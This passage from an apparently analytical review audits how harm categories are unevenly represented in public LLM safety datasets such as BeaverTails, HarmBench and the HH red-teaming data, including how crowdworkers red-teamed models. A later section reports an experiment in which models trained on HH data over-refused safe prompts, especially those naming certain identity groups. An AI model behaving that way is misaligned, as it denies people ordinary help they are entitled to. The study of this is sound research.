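A silhouette score near 1 means that a prompt is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means that it is on a border. The average score was highest with six clusters, at about 0.47, so prompts were typically about half as far from their own cluster as from the next one. This indicates real groups with considerable overlap. Another common test suggested five clusters, but the researchers chose six, partly because the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy led them to expect a larger number.

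Finally, GPT-4 labeled each cluster with a name from the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy, based on four of the cluster's prompts. The five most distinct clusters were labeled hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. On the map, GretelAI's prompts concentrated in the privacy area and WildGuardMix's in the self-harm area. If this pattern is right, safety datasets differ too much for general statements about them to be reliable, and at least one widely used dataset has a lot of material on self-harm.

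This finding is a lead to follow up, for several reasons. Bennion and colleagues accepted an 85% confidence level instead of the usual 95% to keep the required samples small enough for all five datasets, which raises the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones. The cluster names are also uncertain, because GPT-4 was given only four prompts from each group of hundreds or more, and it never used the option to answer "Other". K-means puts every prompt in some cluster, so the self-harm cluster may contain many prompts about other things.

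Prompt length is the most serious problem. The two datasets that stood out, GretelAI and WildGuardMix, have median prompt lengths above 700 characters, while the medians of the other three are between 55 and 136. Long scenarios resemble each other in style as well as subject, so the embedding model may have grouped them partly by style. Bennion and colleagues mention length as a confound, but they did not run the obvious check of repeating the clustering with prompts of similar length.

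The silhouette score also measures how well the clusters separate in the two-dimensional UMAP map, not in the original data. UMAP tends to pull similar points together and can distort distances, and the team picked settings that gave a high score with little computing time. The score of 0.47 is therefore some evidence that the map has distinct regions, but weak evidence that harms naturally fall into six kinds.

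### How labelling errors distort the counts

Rare categories are easy to overcount. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 prompts in a dataset are about self-harm. A labeller recognises 90% of them, and wrongly applies the self-harm label to 1% of the other 9,900 prompts. The count is then 90 real self-harm prompts plus 99 others, or 189. This is almost double the true number, and over half of the prompts counted are not about self-harm.

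The same error rates affect a common category much less. If 4,000 of the prompts are about fraud, the labeller finds 3,600 of them and wrongly adds 60 others, for a count of 3,660. The true ratio of fraud to self-harm is 40 to 1, but the measured ratio is about 19 to 1. Datasets therefore tend to look more balanced than they are when the error rates are the same for every category.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. If r is the share of real cases that the labeller finds, f the share of other prompts that it wrongly includes, and N the total, then

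true count = (measured count − f × N) / (r − f).

In the self-harm example, this gives (189 − 100) / 0.89 = 100. But the correction needs r and f for each category, and a small error in f greatly affects the result for a rare harm. If the labeller wrongly included 2% of the other prompts instead of 1%, the count would be 288 instead of 189.

Error rates differ widely between harms. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on 1,176 prompts from AILuminate. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of assigned labels that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.78 for physical harm, 0.73 for sexual content and 0.68 for self-harm, but 0.51 for hate and defamation, 0.42 for harmful advice, 0.39 for sensitive information and 0.38 for non-violent crimes. When the models in the study missed a harm,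 they mostly labelled the prompt safe instead of choosing another category.

An audit that relied on this model could find many violence prompts and few privacy prompts in a dataset with equal numbers of both. When Cruz Filho and colleagues used the model to label their training data, it missed the privacy category so often in a set of 1,711 prompts with made-up personal details that they added the label themselves. Self-harm was the smallest of the seven categories in their training data, with about 1,300 of roughly 97,000 prompts, or around 4% of the harmful ones. The model recognises self-harm comparatively well, so labelling errors are less likely to explain the shortage. By contrast, its weak scores on hate and non-violent crime suggest that a count could understate those categories, which is a problem for the common claim.

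Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category definitions for some of the weak scores. Harmful advice scored poorly with every model they tried, from a tiny network to the 8-billion-parameter guard, and they reason that a failure at every scale must lie in the category. Their category included advice on committing crimes, which overlaps with the crime category. However, the small models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels and probably copied its mistakes, which weakens the argument. The reference labels are also uncertain, because the team converted them from other taxonomies and did not measure how accurate the conversion was.

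Similar gaps appear with other guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of them against platforms' own safety policies. On Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation, a form of deception.

LLM judges disagree most about requests whose harm is least obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs rate prompts as safe, dual-use (open to both good and bad purposes) or unsafe. The prompts included 300 requests for decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests about overt harms, including violence, self-harm and crime. Every judge rated fewer than 10% of the overt requests as safe. For the regulated fields, Llama 3.3 rated 81% as safe and Gemma 3 rated 13%. An audit that counted all the other regulated-field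 requests as potentially harmful would find about 57 using Llama 3.3 and 262 using Gemma 3.

The judges also assessed GPT-4o mini's replies to these requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On whether an English reply was safe, alpha was 0.60 for the overt harms and −0.04 for the regulated fields. The judges still gave matching answers 74% of the time in the regulated fields, because most of them called nearly every reply safe.

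Raw agreement is just as misleading for rare harms. Two labellers who each mark a random 1% of prompts as self-harm will agree on about 98% of the prompts by chance. The study has no human labels, so it shows that the judges are inconsistent but not which are right. The study also tested judgements of whether a text was safe, not which category it belonged to, but the two are connected because an audit has to decide which items are harmful before sorting them into categories.

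A useful check would be to have people label a sample from every category, with extra prompts from the rare ones and some that the labeller called safe. The 597-question sample in *Bench-2-CoP* was a step in this direction, but a sample of, for example, 50 questions from each of the 22 categories would have given more information about the neglected ones.

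## Which harms are overrepresented?

Requests about fraud, hacking and theft are the most clearly overrepresented in public safety datasets. Whether violence or hate is also overrepresented depends on the dataset and what its categories include. The evidence comes from one audit that sorted the prompts of ten datasets into a shared taxonomy, and from category counts for individual datasets.

### The SORRY-Bench audit

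While building SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues ran the audit to see how unevenly earlier test sets covered the harms in their new taxonomy. They report auditing ten prior datasets, but the passage cites eleven works, nine from 2022 or 2023 and two, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, from 2024. The results therefore describe an early generation of datasets.

GPT-4 sorted the prompts into the 44 categories and a 45th, "Others", for requests that were neutral or unclear. It had to choose a single category for each prompt, so a request that involved two harms counted towards only one. The sorted collection held 3,656 prompts, or about 83 for each of the 44 categories if spread evenly.

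Public LLM safety datasets had disproportionately many prompts about system intrusion (mostly hacking), fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. They had too few about self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations involving personal information, such as requests for someone's phone number.

Xie and colleagues chart the counts and, in their abstract, describe self-harm as "over 3x" less represented than fraud. In their introduction they put the gap at "nearly 3x", but there they compare self-harm with fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. The two figures are compatible. For example, if there were 50 prompts on self-harm, 160 on fraud and 140 on each of the other two, fraud would have 3.2 times as many prompts as self-harm, and the three larger categories would average 2.9 times as many.

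After the SORRY-Bench team removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts, many categories had fewer than the ten prompts the benchmark needed for each, so the team had to write new ones.

Pooling the datasets gives the large ones more influence. FFT has about 2,000 prompts on factuality, fairness and toxicity, whereas SimpleSafetyTests has 100 on subjects such as scams and suicide. FFT may therefore account for much of the surplus of social stereotypes. ToxicChat, which collects real conversations between users and chatbots, may also account for some of the surplus of sexual content. Confirming either explanation would require counting the harm categories in each dataset separately.

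The category boundaries also affect the result, especially for privacy. The system intrusion category's full name includes "Data Privacy and Confidentiality Violations", so some privacy requests count toward one of the heaviest categories. Others count as harassment, whose definition includes invading someone's privacy. The light category covers only requests about personally identifiable information. The audit thus found a shortage of one type of privacy request, and grouping all privacy requests together might have shown a smaller shortage or none.

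The self-harm category is similarly narrow. Xie and colleagues use a request for a website that promotes anorexia as their example of a separate category, "Harmful and Unhealthy Behaviors Promotion". SimpleSafetyTests groups suicide, self-harm and eating disorders together, so sorting its prompts into the 44 categories would probably move some of them out of self-harm.

The main categories named in earlier benchmarks provide a rough check that does not depend on GPT-4's sorting. In Xie and colleagues' overview, six benchmarks name fraud or scams, five name violence or physical harm, and five name hate. Four name privacy as a type of harmful request, two name self-harm or suicide, and one names psychological manipulation. These counts don't measure the number of prompts, and a benchmark can cover a harm under a broader heading. But the ranking matches the audit's result for self-harm, and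 privacy is much closer to violence and hate than the common claim suggests.

### BeaverTails: what the labels count

*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh et al., 2024) lists how many labels each BeaverTails category has in the training and test sets, and the table below adds the two together. Each entry in the dataset is one annotation of a question-answer pair, and 185,071 of the 333,963 entries are labeled unsafe.

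| BeaverTails category | Labels | Share of unsafe entries | Share of all harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 47.9% | 28.4% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 66,721 | 36.1% | 21.4% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 17.4% | 10.3% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 26,778 | 14.5% | 8.6% |
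| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Privacy violation | 16,517 | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 7,617 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 4,243 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,735 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
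| Child abuse | 1,840 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The two share columns differ because annotators could give an entry several labels. The 185,071 unsafe entries have 312,266 harm labels, or about 1.7 each. The imbalance ratio, calculated from the shares of labels, is 48, and the total variation distance from equal shares is 0.43. Normalised entropy is 0.80, which may seem fairly even, although self-harm has less than 1% of the labels.

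Violence appears to be the most common harm, with a label on nearly half of the unsafe entries, but the category is much broader than its name. Ji, Liu and colleagues define it to include helping with or encouraging illegal activities, and their instructions to annotators list "teaching criminal methods" as an example. An answer that explains how to steal a car qualifies for both the violence label and the financial and property crime label, even if nobody would get hurt. They report a notable correlation between the violence and non-violent unethical behaviour categories, and attribute it to this breadth.

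The 88,589 labels cover both physical violence and practical help with many other crimes, and the totals do not show the proportion of each. The labels are good evidence that BeaverTails contains a lot of material on wrongdoing in general, but weak evidence that it contains too much violence.

The financial category is also broad, covering hacking and copyright problems as well as fraud and theft. It has 14 times as many labels as self-harm, while Xie and colleagues found a roughly threefold gap between fraud and self-harm. Part of the difference must come from comparing a broad category with a single type of crime.

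A category can also have far fewer prompts than labels. Each prompt has about six answers and each answer has more than three annotations, so one prompt accounts for about 20 entries on average. If every entry for a self-harm prompt had the self-harm label, the 2,256 labels would come from only about 114 prompts. The true number is probably higher, because some answers were safe and some annotators disagreed, but it could easily be in the low hundreds.

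Because safe answers get no harm label, the shares also depend on how often Alpaca-7B answered safely in each category. If it answered self-harm prompts safely more often than theft prompts, the labels would understate the share of self-harm prompts relative to theft prompts.

Small categories limit what researchers can do with the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed 1,500 training samples for each of the three categories they studied. Child abuse had 1,664, so they used almost all of them. Those samples were annotations of a much smaller number of prompts, so they must have contained many near-repeats.

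### PKU-SafeRLHF and later relabelling

Ji, Hong and colleagues used models to generate most of the 44,600 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails, instead of relying on collected questions. For each harm category, they wrote guidelines and examples and asked the model for three prompts at a time, ranging from minor to severe harm.

This procedure gives the builders more control over the mix, but the result was still uneven. Ji, Hong and colleagues plan a more balanced distribution and more data for underrepresented categories. Severity was also uneven. Of the unsafe question-answer pairs, 72.5% were labeled "moderate", 14% "severe" and 13.5% "minor", although the model was instructed to write a prompt at each level. The definitions may explain much of this, since "moderate" covers harm that usually breaks the law and may seriously hurt individuals, as most ordinary crime does.

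PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 harm categories also overlap because annotators could assign several labels. "Economic Crime" and "White-Collar Crime" overlap most, with a correlation of 0.55. An answer about embezzlement could count under both, so a table of label shares would make financial crime look larger than it would with a single fraud category. Privacy violation and cybercrime also often occur together. In both BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, adding up related categories counts many pairs twice.

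Later work has relabelled some of this data, but with coarser categories than the SORRY-Bench audit. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes training small add-on modules that each correct one category of harmful answer. The researchers used a guard model, Granite Guardian, to sort examples from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA into six categories: general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and violence. Self-harm and privacy have no category of their own, so totals for the six could not show whether either is scarce.

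The examples that Campbell and colleagues sorted also have a different mix of harms from the original datasets. From BeaverTails, they kept only prompts with at least one safe and one unsafe answer, then paired every unsafe answer with every safe one. A prompt with three answers of each kind produces nine training examples, a prompt with one safe and five unsafe answers produces five, and a prompt that the model always answered unsafely produces none. This removes harms that the model got wrong every time and gives more weight to harms it handled inconsistently.

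Even after this reshuffling, the types differed in size, so Campbell and colleagues had to compensate. They weighted each training example by the size of the smallest type divided by the size of the example's own type. If the smallest type had 500 examples and violence had 5,000, each violence example would count a tenth as much as an example of the smallest type.

### HarmBench: a surplus of copyright

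HarmBench consists of harmful requests written by hand to test models, so its counts are of prompts rather than labels on answers. The counts for its seven categories, listed below, add up to 398.

| HarmBench category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 | 25% |
| Cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion | 67 | 17% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 65 | 16% |
| Illegal activities | 63 | 16% |
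| Chemical and biological weapons or drugs | 56 | 14% |
| Harassment and bullying | 25 | 6% |
| General harm | 22 | 6% |

Copyright has more prompts than any other category. Harassment, the category closest to hate speech, has a quarter as many, and violence has no category. The imbalance ratio is 4.5, far lower than BeaverTails' 48. Copyright is hardly prominent in BeaverTails, where annotators could file it under financial crime along with many other things.

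None of the seven category names refers to self-harm, privacy or manipulation. Prompts on these subjects could appear in a broader category such as "General harm", but that category has only 22 prompts for everything that does not fit elsewhere.

### Skew within "illegal activities"

Several older benchmarks have a single category for illegal activities, which can hide large differences between crimes. SORRY-Bench's domain of crimes and torts, for example, includes self-harm, animal-related crimes and personal-information violations, the three categories that Xie and colleagues found to be scarce. It also includes system intrusion and fraud, two of the most common. Counting prompts only by domain would have shown many about crime and hidden the shortages in those three categories.

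The BeaverTails counts show how uneven coverage within a broad harm category can be. Five of the dataset's categories are mainly about particular kinds of crime or abuse. Merged into one "illegal activities" category, they would have 59,231 labels, about 19% of the total, and form the third-largest category in the dataset. That category would appear well covered, but 54% of its labels would be for financial and property crime and 31% for drugs and weapons. Animal abuse would have 7%, terrorism and organised crime 5%, and child abuse 3%.

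A benchmark score for the merged category would depend mostly on how a model handles theft, fraud and drugs. A model could fail every child abuse prompt and lose only a few points. The common claim that "explicit crime" is overrepresented has the same problem, since datasets can have too many prompts on fraud or hacking and too few on equally serious crimes.

### The common claim, harm by harm

The next table shows the three sets of counts for the six harms in the common claim. The BeaverTails percentages are shares of all harm labels, and an even split would give each category about 7%. For HarmBench, an even split would be about 14% of prompts per category.

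| Harm | Xie and colleagues: prompts from earlier datasets | BeaverTails: labels on question-answer pairs | HarmBench: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Not among the heavy categories they name | 28%, but includes help with non-violent crime | No category |
| Hate | Social stereotypes heavy | 10% hate speech, 9% discrimination | 6% harassment and bullying |
| Explicit crime | System intrusion and fraud heavy, animal-related crimes light | 10% financial and property crime, 1% terrorism and organised crime | 17% cybercrime, 16% illegal activities |
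| Manipulation | No category of its own | No category | No category |
| Privacy | Personal-information violations light | 5%, seventh of 14 categories | No category |
| Self-harm | Light | 1%, second smallest | No category |

The evidence of overrepresentation is strongest for crime. Fraud and hacking are heavily represented in the SORRY-Bench audit, and cybercrime has more than an equal share of HarmBench. Financial and property crime has more than an equal share of BeaverTails, where the huge violence category also contains help with crime. This agreement is meaningful because the three sources use different taxonomies and BeaverTails also uses a different unit of counting. But the surplus applies to a few common crimes, and several other crimes are among the rarest subjects.

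The evidence that violence is overrepresented comes almost entirely from the BeaverTails label, which covers much more than physical violence. Xie and colleagues had a separate category for violent crimes and did not name it among the overrepresented ones. Because the BeaverTails label is so broad, its total does not show that refusal data is mostly about physical attacks, though a reader would probably assume so.

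Hate is above its equal share in BeaverTails, but it does not dominate. Hate speech and discrimination labels often occur on the same entry, and together they cover between 16% and 31% of the unsafe entries, depending on how often the two labels overlap. In the SORRY-Bench audit, the surplus was in requests to promote social stereotypes, a category related to hate speech but separate from those for insults. HarmBench has comparatively little of either. The evidence supports a moderate surplus of hate in some datasets, depending on whether stereotypes count as hate.

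Privacy is not clearly neglected by number of items. In BeaverTails, it is slightly below its equal share but has more than twice as many labels as sexual content. The SORRY-Bench audit found a shortage of requests for people's personal data, but it counted some other privacy requests in the large hacking category. The clustering study by Bennion and colleagues found one dataset concentrated on privacy, so the amount of privacy data varies widely between datasets.

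The evidence of underrepresentation is strongest for self-harm. It is among the smallest categories in both Xie and colleagues' prompt counts and the BeaverTails labels, and few of the earlier benchmarks name it as a main category. The main evidence against a general shortage comes from the clustering study, which placed many WildGuardMix prompts in a self-harm group, though the long prompts in that dataset make the grouping uncertain.

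We can't tell from the category counts how well manipulation is represented, because deceptive requests are included under other names, often in large numbers. Xie and colleagues put them under "Fraud, Scams, and Deception", one of their heavily represented categories. The BeaverTails annotation instructions put deception, cheating and bullying under non-violent unethical behaviour, the second-largest category, along with pranks and plagiarism. A request for ways to make a partner doubt their own memory would probably go there too. Someone would have to read the 66,721 entries in that category, or the prompts behind them, to find out how many are about manipulating a person and how many are about cheating in an exam.

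## Where does the skew come from?

Some of the skew starts with the people who write the prompts, and later datasets copy it. The best evidence for both steps concerns the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Much less evidence supports other possible causes, such as the ease of writing about crime or the wish to spare annotators distressing subjects.

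### Instructions without a definition of harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Paid online crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each of its turns. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the red-teaming data, they tried to get harmful replies out of the model and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues largely left the workers to decide what "harmful" meant, hoping that the resulting variety would make the data as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

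The "harmless" part of the dataset consists of these red-teaming conversations. Its core has 42,000 comparisons between replies, usually about four per conversation, so it comes from only about 10,500 conversations.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the red-teaming more fully in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and they released 38,961 of the attacks as a separate dataset. They told workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and gave them a short list of example topics. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. These instructions left the subject open, but "obnoxious" and "offensive" describe rude language better than they describe fraud or manipulation, so the wording may have encouraged insults. Nobody has tested this by giving one group of workers a different wording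 or a definition of harm.

A small group of workers strongly influenced the mix. About 50 of the red team's 324 members wrote around 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each. A single prolific worker who liked asking about drugs could therefore have added hundreds of attacks on that topic. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. This should have limited repetition, but it does not guarantee that anyone thought of a particular harm.

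The workers' backgrounds may also have contributed to the skew. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 82% were white and none were under 25. People in other groups might have thought of other harms, such as those that teenagers face online. Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether background influenced the choice of topic, because they collected the survey anonymously.

### What the workers wrote

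In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the HH dataset, which others had already used to train more than 200 models. They grouped its red-teaming prompts into ten clusters with k-means, the method that Bennion and colleagues applied to five other datasets, and named each cluster.

| Cluster | What typical prompts are about |
|---|---|
| Racist language | Claims that everyone in an ethnic group is a criminal |
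| Offensive language | Swear words, insults about a person's body |
| Theft | Robbing a gas station, embezzling money |
| Other illegal activities | Unmarked guns, fake vaccine cards |
| Drugs | Where to buy illegal drugs |
| Violence | Rape, drugging someone in a bar |
| Harmful pranks | Giving a dog drugs, setting fire to dog mess on a neighbour's porch |
| Sexual content | Propositions to the assistant |
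| Privacy | Home addresses of actors and senators |
| Irrelevant | The noises dinosaurs made |

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that most workers took harm to mean something racist, violent or illegal. The clusters fit this reading, since three are about nonviolent crime, one is about violence and one is about racism. There is also a cluster about privacy, but none about self-harm or manipulation.

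The clusters are weaker evidence about the exact mix. Chehbouni and colleagues do not report how many prompts each one contains, so the theft cluster might be much larger or much smaller than the privacy cluster. Since a sixth of the workers wrote most of the attacks, the view of harm that dominates the prompts may also not be the view of most workers. The lack of a self-harm cluster suggests that self-harm was not one of the workers' main subjects, but a few hundred prompts about it could have ended up in the violence cluster or another nearby one.

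The prompts also vary greatly in severity. Some workers asked about farts or alphabet soup, and others about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so a model trains on all of these with equal weight.

A comparison by Ganguli and colleagues suggests that the choice of red-teamers affects which harms appear. OpenAI's red team for the image generator DALL·E 2 consisted of experts chosen for their fields. They reported some of the same harms as Anthropic's crowdworkers, including bias and harassment, but also copyright and trademark problems, which are absent from the categories in Anthropic's data. The comparison is imperfect because copying a protected character may be a more obvious risk for an image generator than for a chatbot.

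### Which replies the workers preferred

A category can have many prompts and still be of little use for training if the preferred replies are poor. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 of the red-teaming conversations to develop a set of labels, then labelled about 4,200 preferred conversations, a random 10% of the total. They accepted the workers' ideas of harm and checked only whether the model had declined the request.

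- They labelled 11.8% "acceptable", meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- Another 44.5% were "unhelpful". The model was harmless only because it failed, for example by misunderstanding the question, repeating it or producing nonsense.
- The remaining 43.7% were "harmful". Workers preferred these replies only because the alternative was worse.

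If these rates held for every subject, 1,000 prompts about privacy would come with only about 118 good example responses. The audit does not break the labels down by cluster, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The labels involve a lot of judgement. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with only one person labelling each. When they labelled a further 400 conversations twice, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.50). The totals hardly changed between the two rounds, with 54 and 60 acceptable, 184 and 183 unhelpful, and 162 and 170 harmful. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the label on any single conversation.

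The workers' choices were also uncertain. Bai and colleagues compared them with the choices of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 samples from the helpful and harmless data combined. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two replies.

### What models learned from the data

Chehbouni and colleagues also counted how often 50 identity terms occur in the two parts of the dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful ones. A model trained on both parts might therefore learn to treat some groups' names as a sign of a harmful request.

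To test this, the researchers trained three base models on three versions of the dataset: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version without the samples whose prompts contained any of the 50 terms. The filter removed only about 4% of the full training data. Each model first trained on the preferred replies, then on the pairs with DPO.

The models were GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, all small and dated even in 2024. Chehbouni and colleagues chose them because newer models might already have had safety training, which would make it unclear which behaviour came from HH. However, the size of the dataset's effect could be very different in a large modern model trained on many other kinds of safety data.

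The researchers tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and generated 25 replies to each prompt. Models trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts. The table shows the refusal rates for the other two versions.

| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, filtered data | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, filtered data |
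|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse more harmful requests, but it also greatly increased over-refusal. The filter reduced over-refusal in GPT-2 and OPT but not in Pythia. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model, so part of its effect was to make the models less cautious in general. In GPT-2 and OPT, however, refusals of safe prompts fell by a larger proportion than refusals of unsafe ones (31% against 20% in GPT-2, and 17% against 5% in OPT), as one would expect if the identity terms had been triggering some of the needless refusals.

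In a second test, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 safe prompts about discrimination from XSTest. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of these prompts when they mentioned African Americans and 88% when they contained the word "hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The model trained on filtered data refused less often for nearly every term. HH therefore probably caused at least part of the over-refusal, although GPT-2 may also have learned associations with particular groups from the web text it originally trained on.

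The refusal rates also include replies in which a model apologised for not understanding, because the researchers counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. When someone asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data replied that it did not understand the question. The researchers think the models learned this from the many preferred replies in which the assistant was confused.

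The experiment varied identity terms, not harm categories, so it can't show whether a shortage of self-harm prompts leads to worse behaviour on self-harm. It suggests how imbalance within a category can cause problems. If the training data mentions a group mostly in hostile prompts, adding more hostile prompts about that group would enlarge the hate category but could make over-refusal worse.

### How later datasets inherit the mix

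BeaverTails reused the crowdworkers' prompts a year later. Ji, Liu and colleagues collected more than 28,000 opening questions from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had released and from Safety-Prompts, a collection made to test Chinese language models. They added context to questions that seemed too short or incomplete. The prompts in the final dataset come from this pool.

BeaverTails also inherited part of its taxonomy. Ji, Liu and colleagues say their 14 categories took "major inspiration" from earlier research on harmful output, and cite Ganguli and colleagues among their three sources. BeaverTails has few self-harm examples, which fits the clusters in the HH audit, where self-harm was not a main subject. But the two datasets share prompts, so they should not count as two independent findings.

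BeaverTails takes some of its prompts from Safety-Prompts, but that does not explain all of its skew. Its labels also depend on how Alpaca-7B answered and on a very broad violence category. Separating these influences would require sorting the original 28,000 prompts into the 14 categories and comparing the result with the published labels.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, provide evidence that researchers still copy categories in this way. They interviewed 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets. Two had taken harmful instructions from AdvBench to build new attacks, and another had used BeaverTails to develop new ways of testing models. All three followed the reused dataset's categories in defining harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that participants rarely challenged such definitions once they had adopted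 them.

Two participants said they reused data because few datasets were available when they did their research. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers in the field had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. Such a researcher has little reason to correct the imbalance between harm categories, since results on a corrected dataset would no longer be comparable. Chehbouni and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 influential papers that cite the HH work. Fewer than half were about safety, and many used the dataset to compare training methods.

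People who reuse a dataset can also make it more skewed. One of the participants who used AdvBench said most of his data was about illegal suggestions because he thought these "most important and most straightforward". He considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another participant removed all 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how the dataset labelled copyright violations. Cybercrime would then be the largest category, at about 22% of the remaining 298 prompts.

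Automatic filters are another source of skew. One interview participant searched real conversations for adversarial prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept only those that had led to a harmful reply according to Llama Guard. Harms that these tools often miss would become rarer at each step. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 was much weaker on sensitive information and non-violent crime than on physical harm, so a filter with similar weaknesses would remove many privacy and fraud prompts while keeping most of the violent ones. The interviews do not include prompt counts from before and after filtering, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

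Some participants noticed problems in the data they reused. The one who had worked with BeaverTails said many of its harmful actions were the same action in different words, and one of the AdvBench users made a similar complaint. Researchers can also easily lose track of where prompts came from. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' overview of datasets traces BeaverTails partly to OpenAI jailbreak prompts, a source that Ji, Liu and colleagues do not list.

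The interviews are good evidence that inheritance happens and of how it works, but not of how common it is. The researchers invited 76 people with the most downloaded, starred and cited datasets, and 22 accepted. Fifteen of those were PhD students and three came from industry. Companies that build private datasets may work differently.

### Causes with less evidence

The most natural explanation for the abundance of ordinary crime is that questions about it are easy to write and the answers are easy to judge. A question about shoplifting takes seconds to write, and almost anyone can tell whether the answer helps a thief. Payment may have strengthened this effect in the Anthropic data. Most of the red team earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so quick ideas paid better per hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on a platform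 where they could pay by the hour.

The interviews give some support to the part of this explanation about judging. One participant said that checking instructions for making poison gas requires professionals. Two others could not decide whether a model that reproduced song lyrics had violated copyright, and a researcher working abroad was unsure how to treat questions about cannabis because the law there differed from his home country's. Of the 22 participants, 19 studied only single exchanges with a model, which are better suited to testing a question about theft than slow emotional manipulation.

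Nobody has measured whether harms that are hard to judge get fewer prompts, and some harms do not fit that explanation. Copyright is hard to judge, yet it is the largest category in HarmBench. Requests for self-harm methods are as short and easy to recognise as requests for theft methods, so ease of writing cannot explain why self-harm prompts are so much rarer.

Concern for annotators might explain the skew better. Ganguli and colleagues worried that the task would harm the red team, so they encouraged workers to choose topics within their own risk tolerance and did not assign sensitive ones. Workers who found suicide or child abuse upsetting could avoid these subjects, and both are among the smallest categories in BeaverTails. However, workers did write about rape and other violent crimes, so not everyone avoided distressing subjects. The policy is documented, but its effect on the mix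 of topics is conjecture. Testing it would require comparing workers who chose their own topics with workers who were assigned them.

Lists of harms drawn up in advance affect which categories a dataset has more clearly than how many prompts each category gets. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who built datasets from scratch usually selected harms from established taxonomies. One participant, who was testing models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act, fixed 22 categories before any red-teaming began. Another collected real conversations first and then grouped them into six types of risk. A fixed list can leave out a harm, as PKU-SafeRLHF's list does with self-harm, or include one that volunteers might not think of. But the number of prompts per category is a separate decision. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench both started from lists, and only SORRY-Bench gave every category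 the same number.

Prompts written by language models can cover more topics than human-written ones but still be uneven across harm categories. One interviewed researcher asked models for prompts in specific risk categories because he found that they covered more topics than human writers did, and added human prompts because he found those more nuanced. But the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, which are mostly model-written, were still uneven. A model with safety training might decline to write prompts about the gravest harms, or might write the same few scenarios repeatedly. Either could produce a skew, but neither the interviews nor the PKU-SafeRLHF project tested for these effects.

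## What is missing on manipulation, privacy and self-harm?

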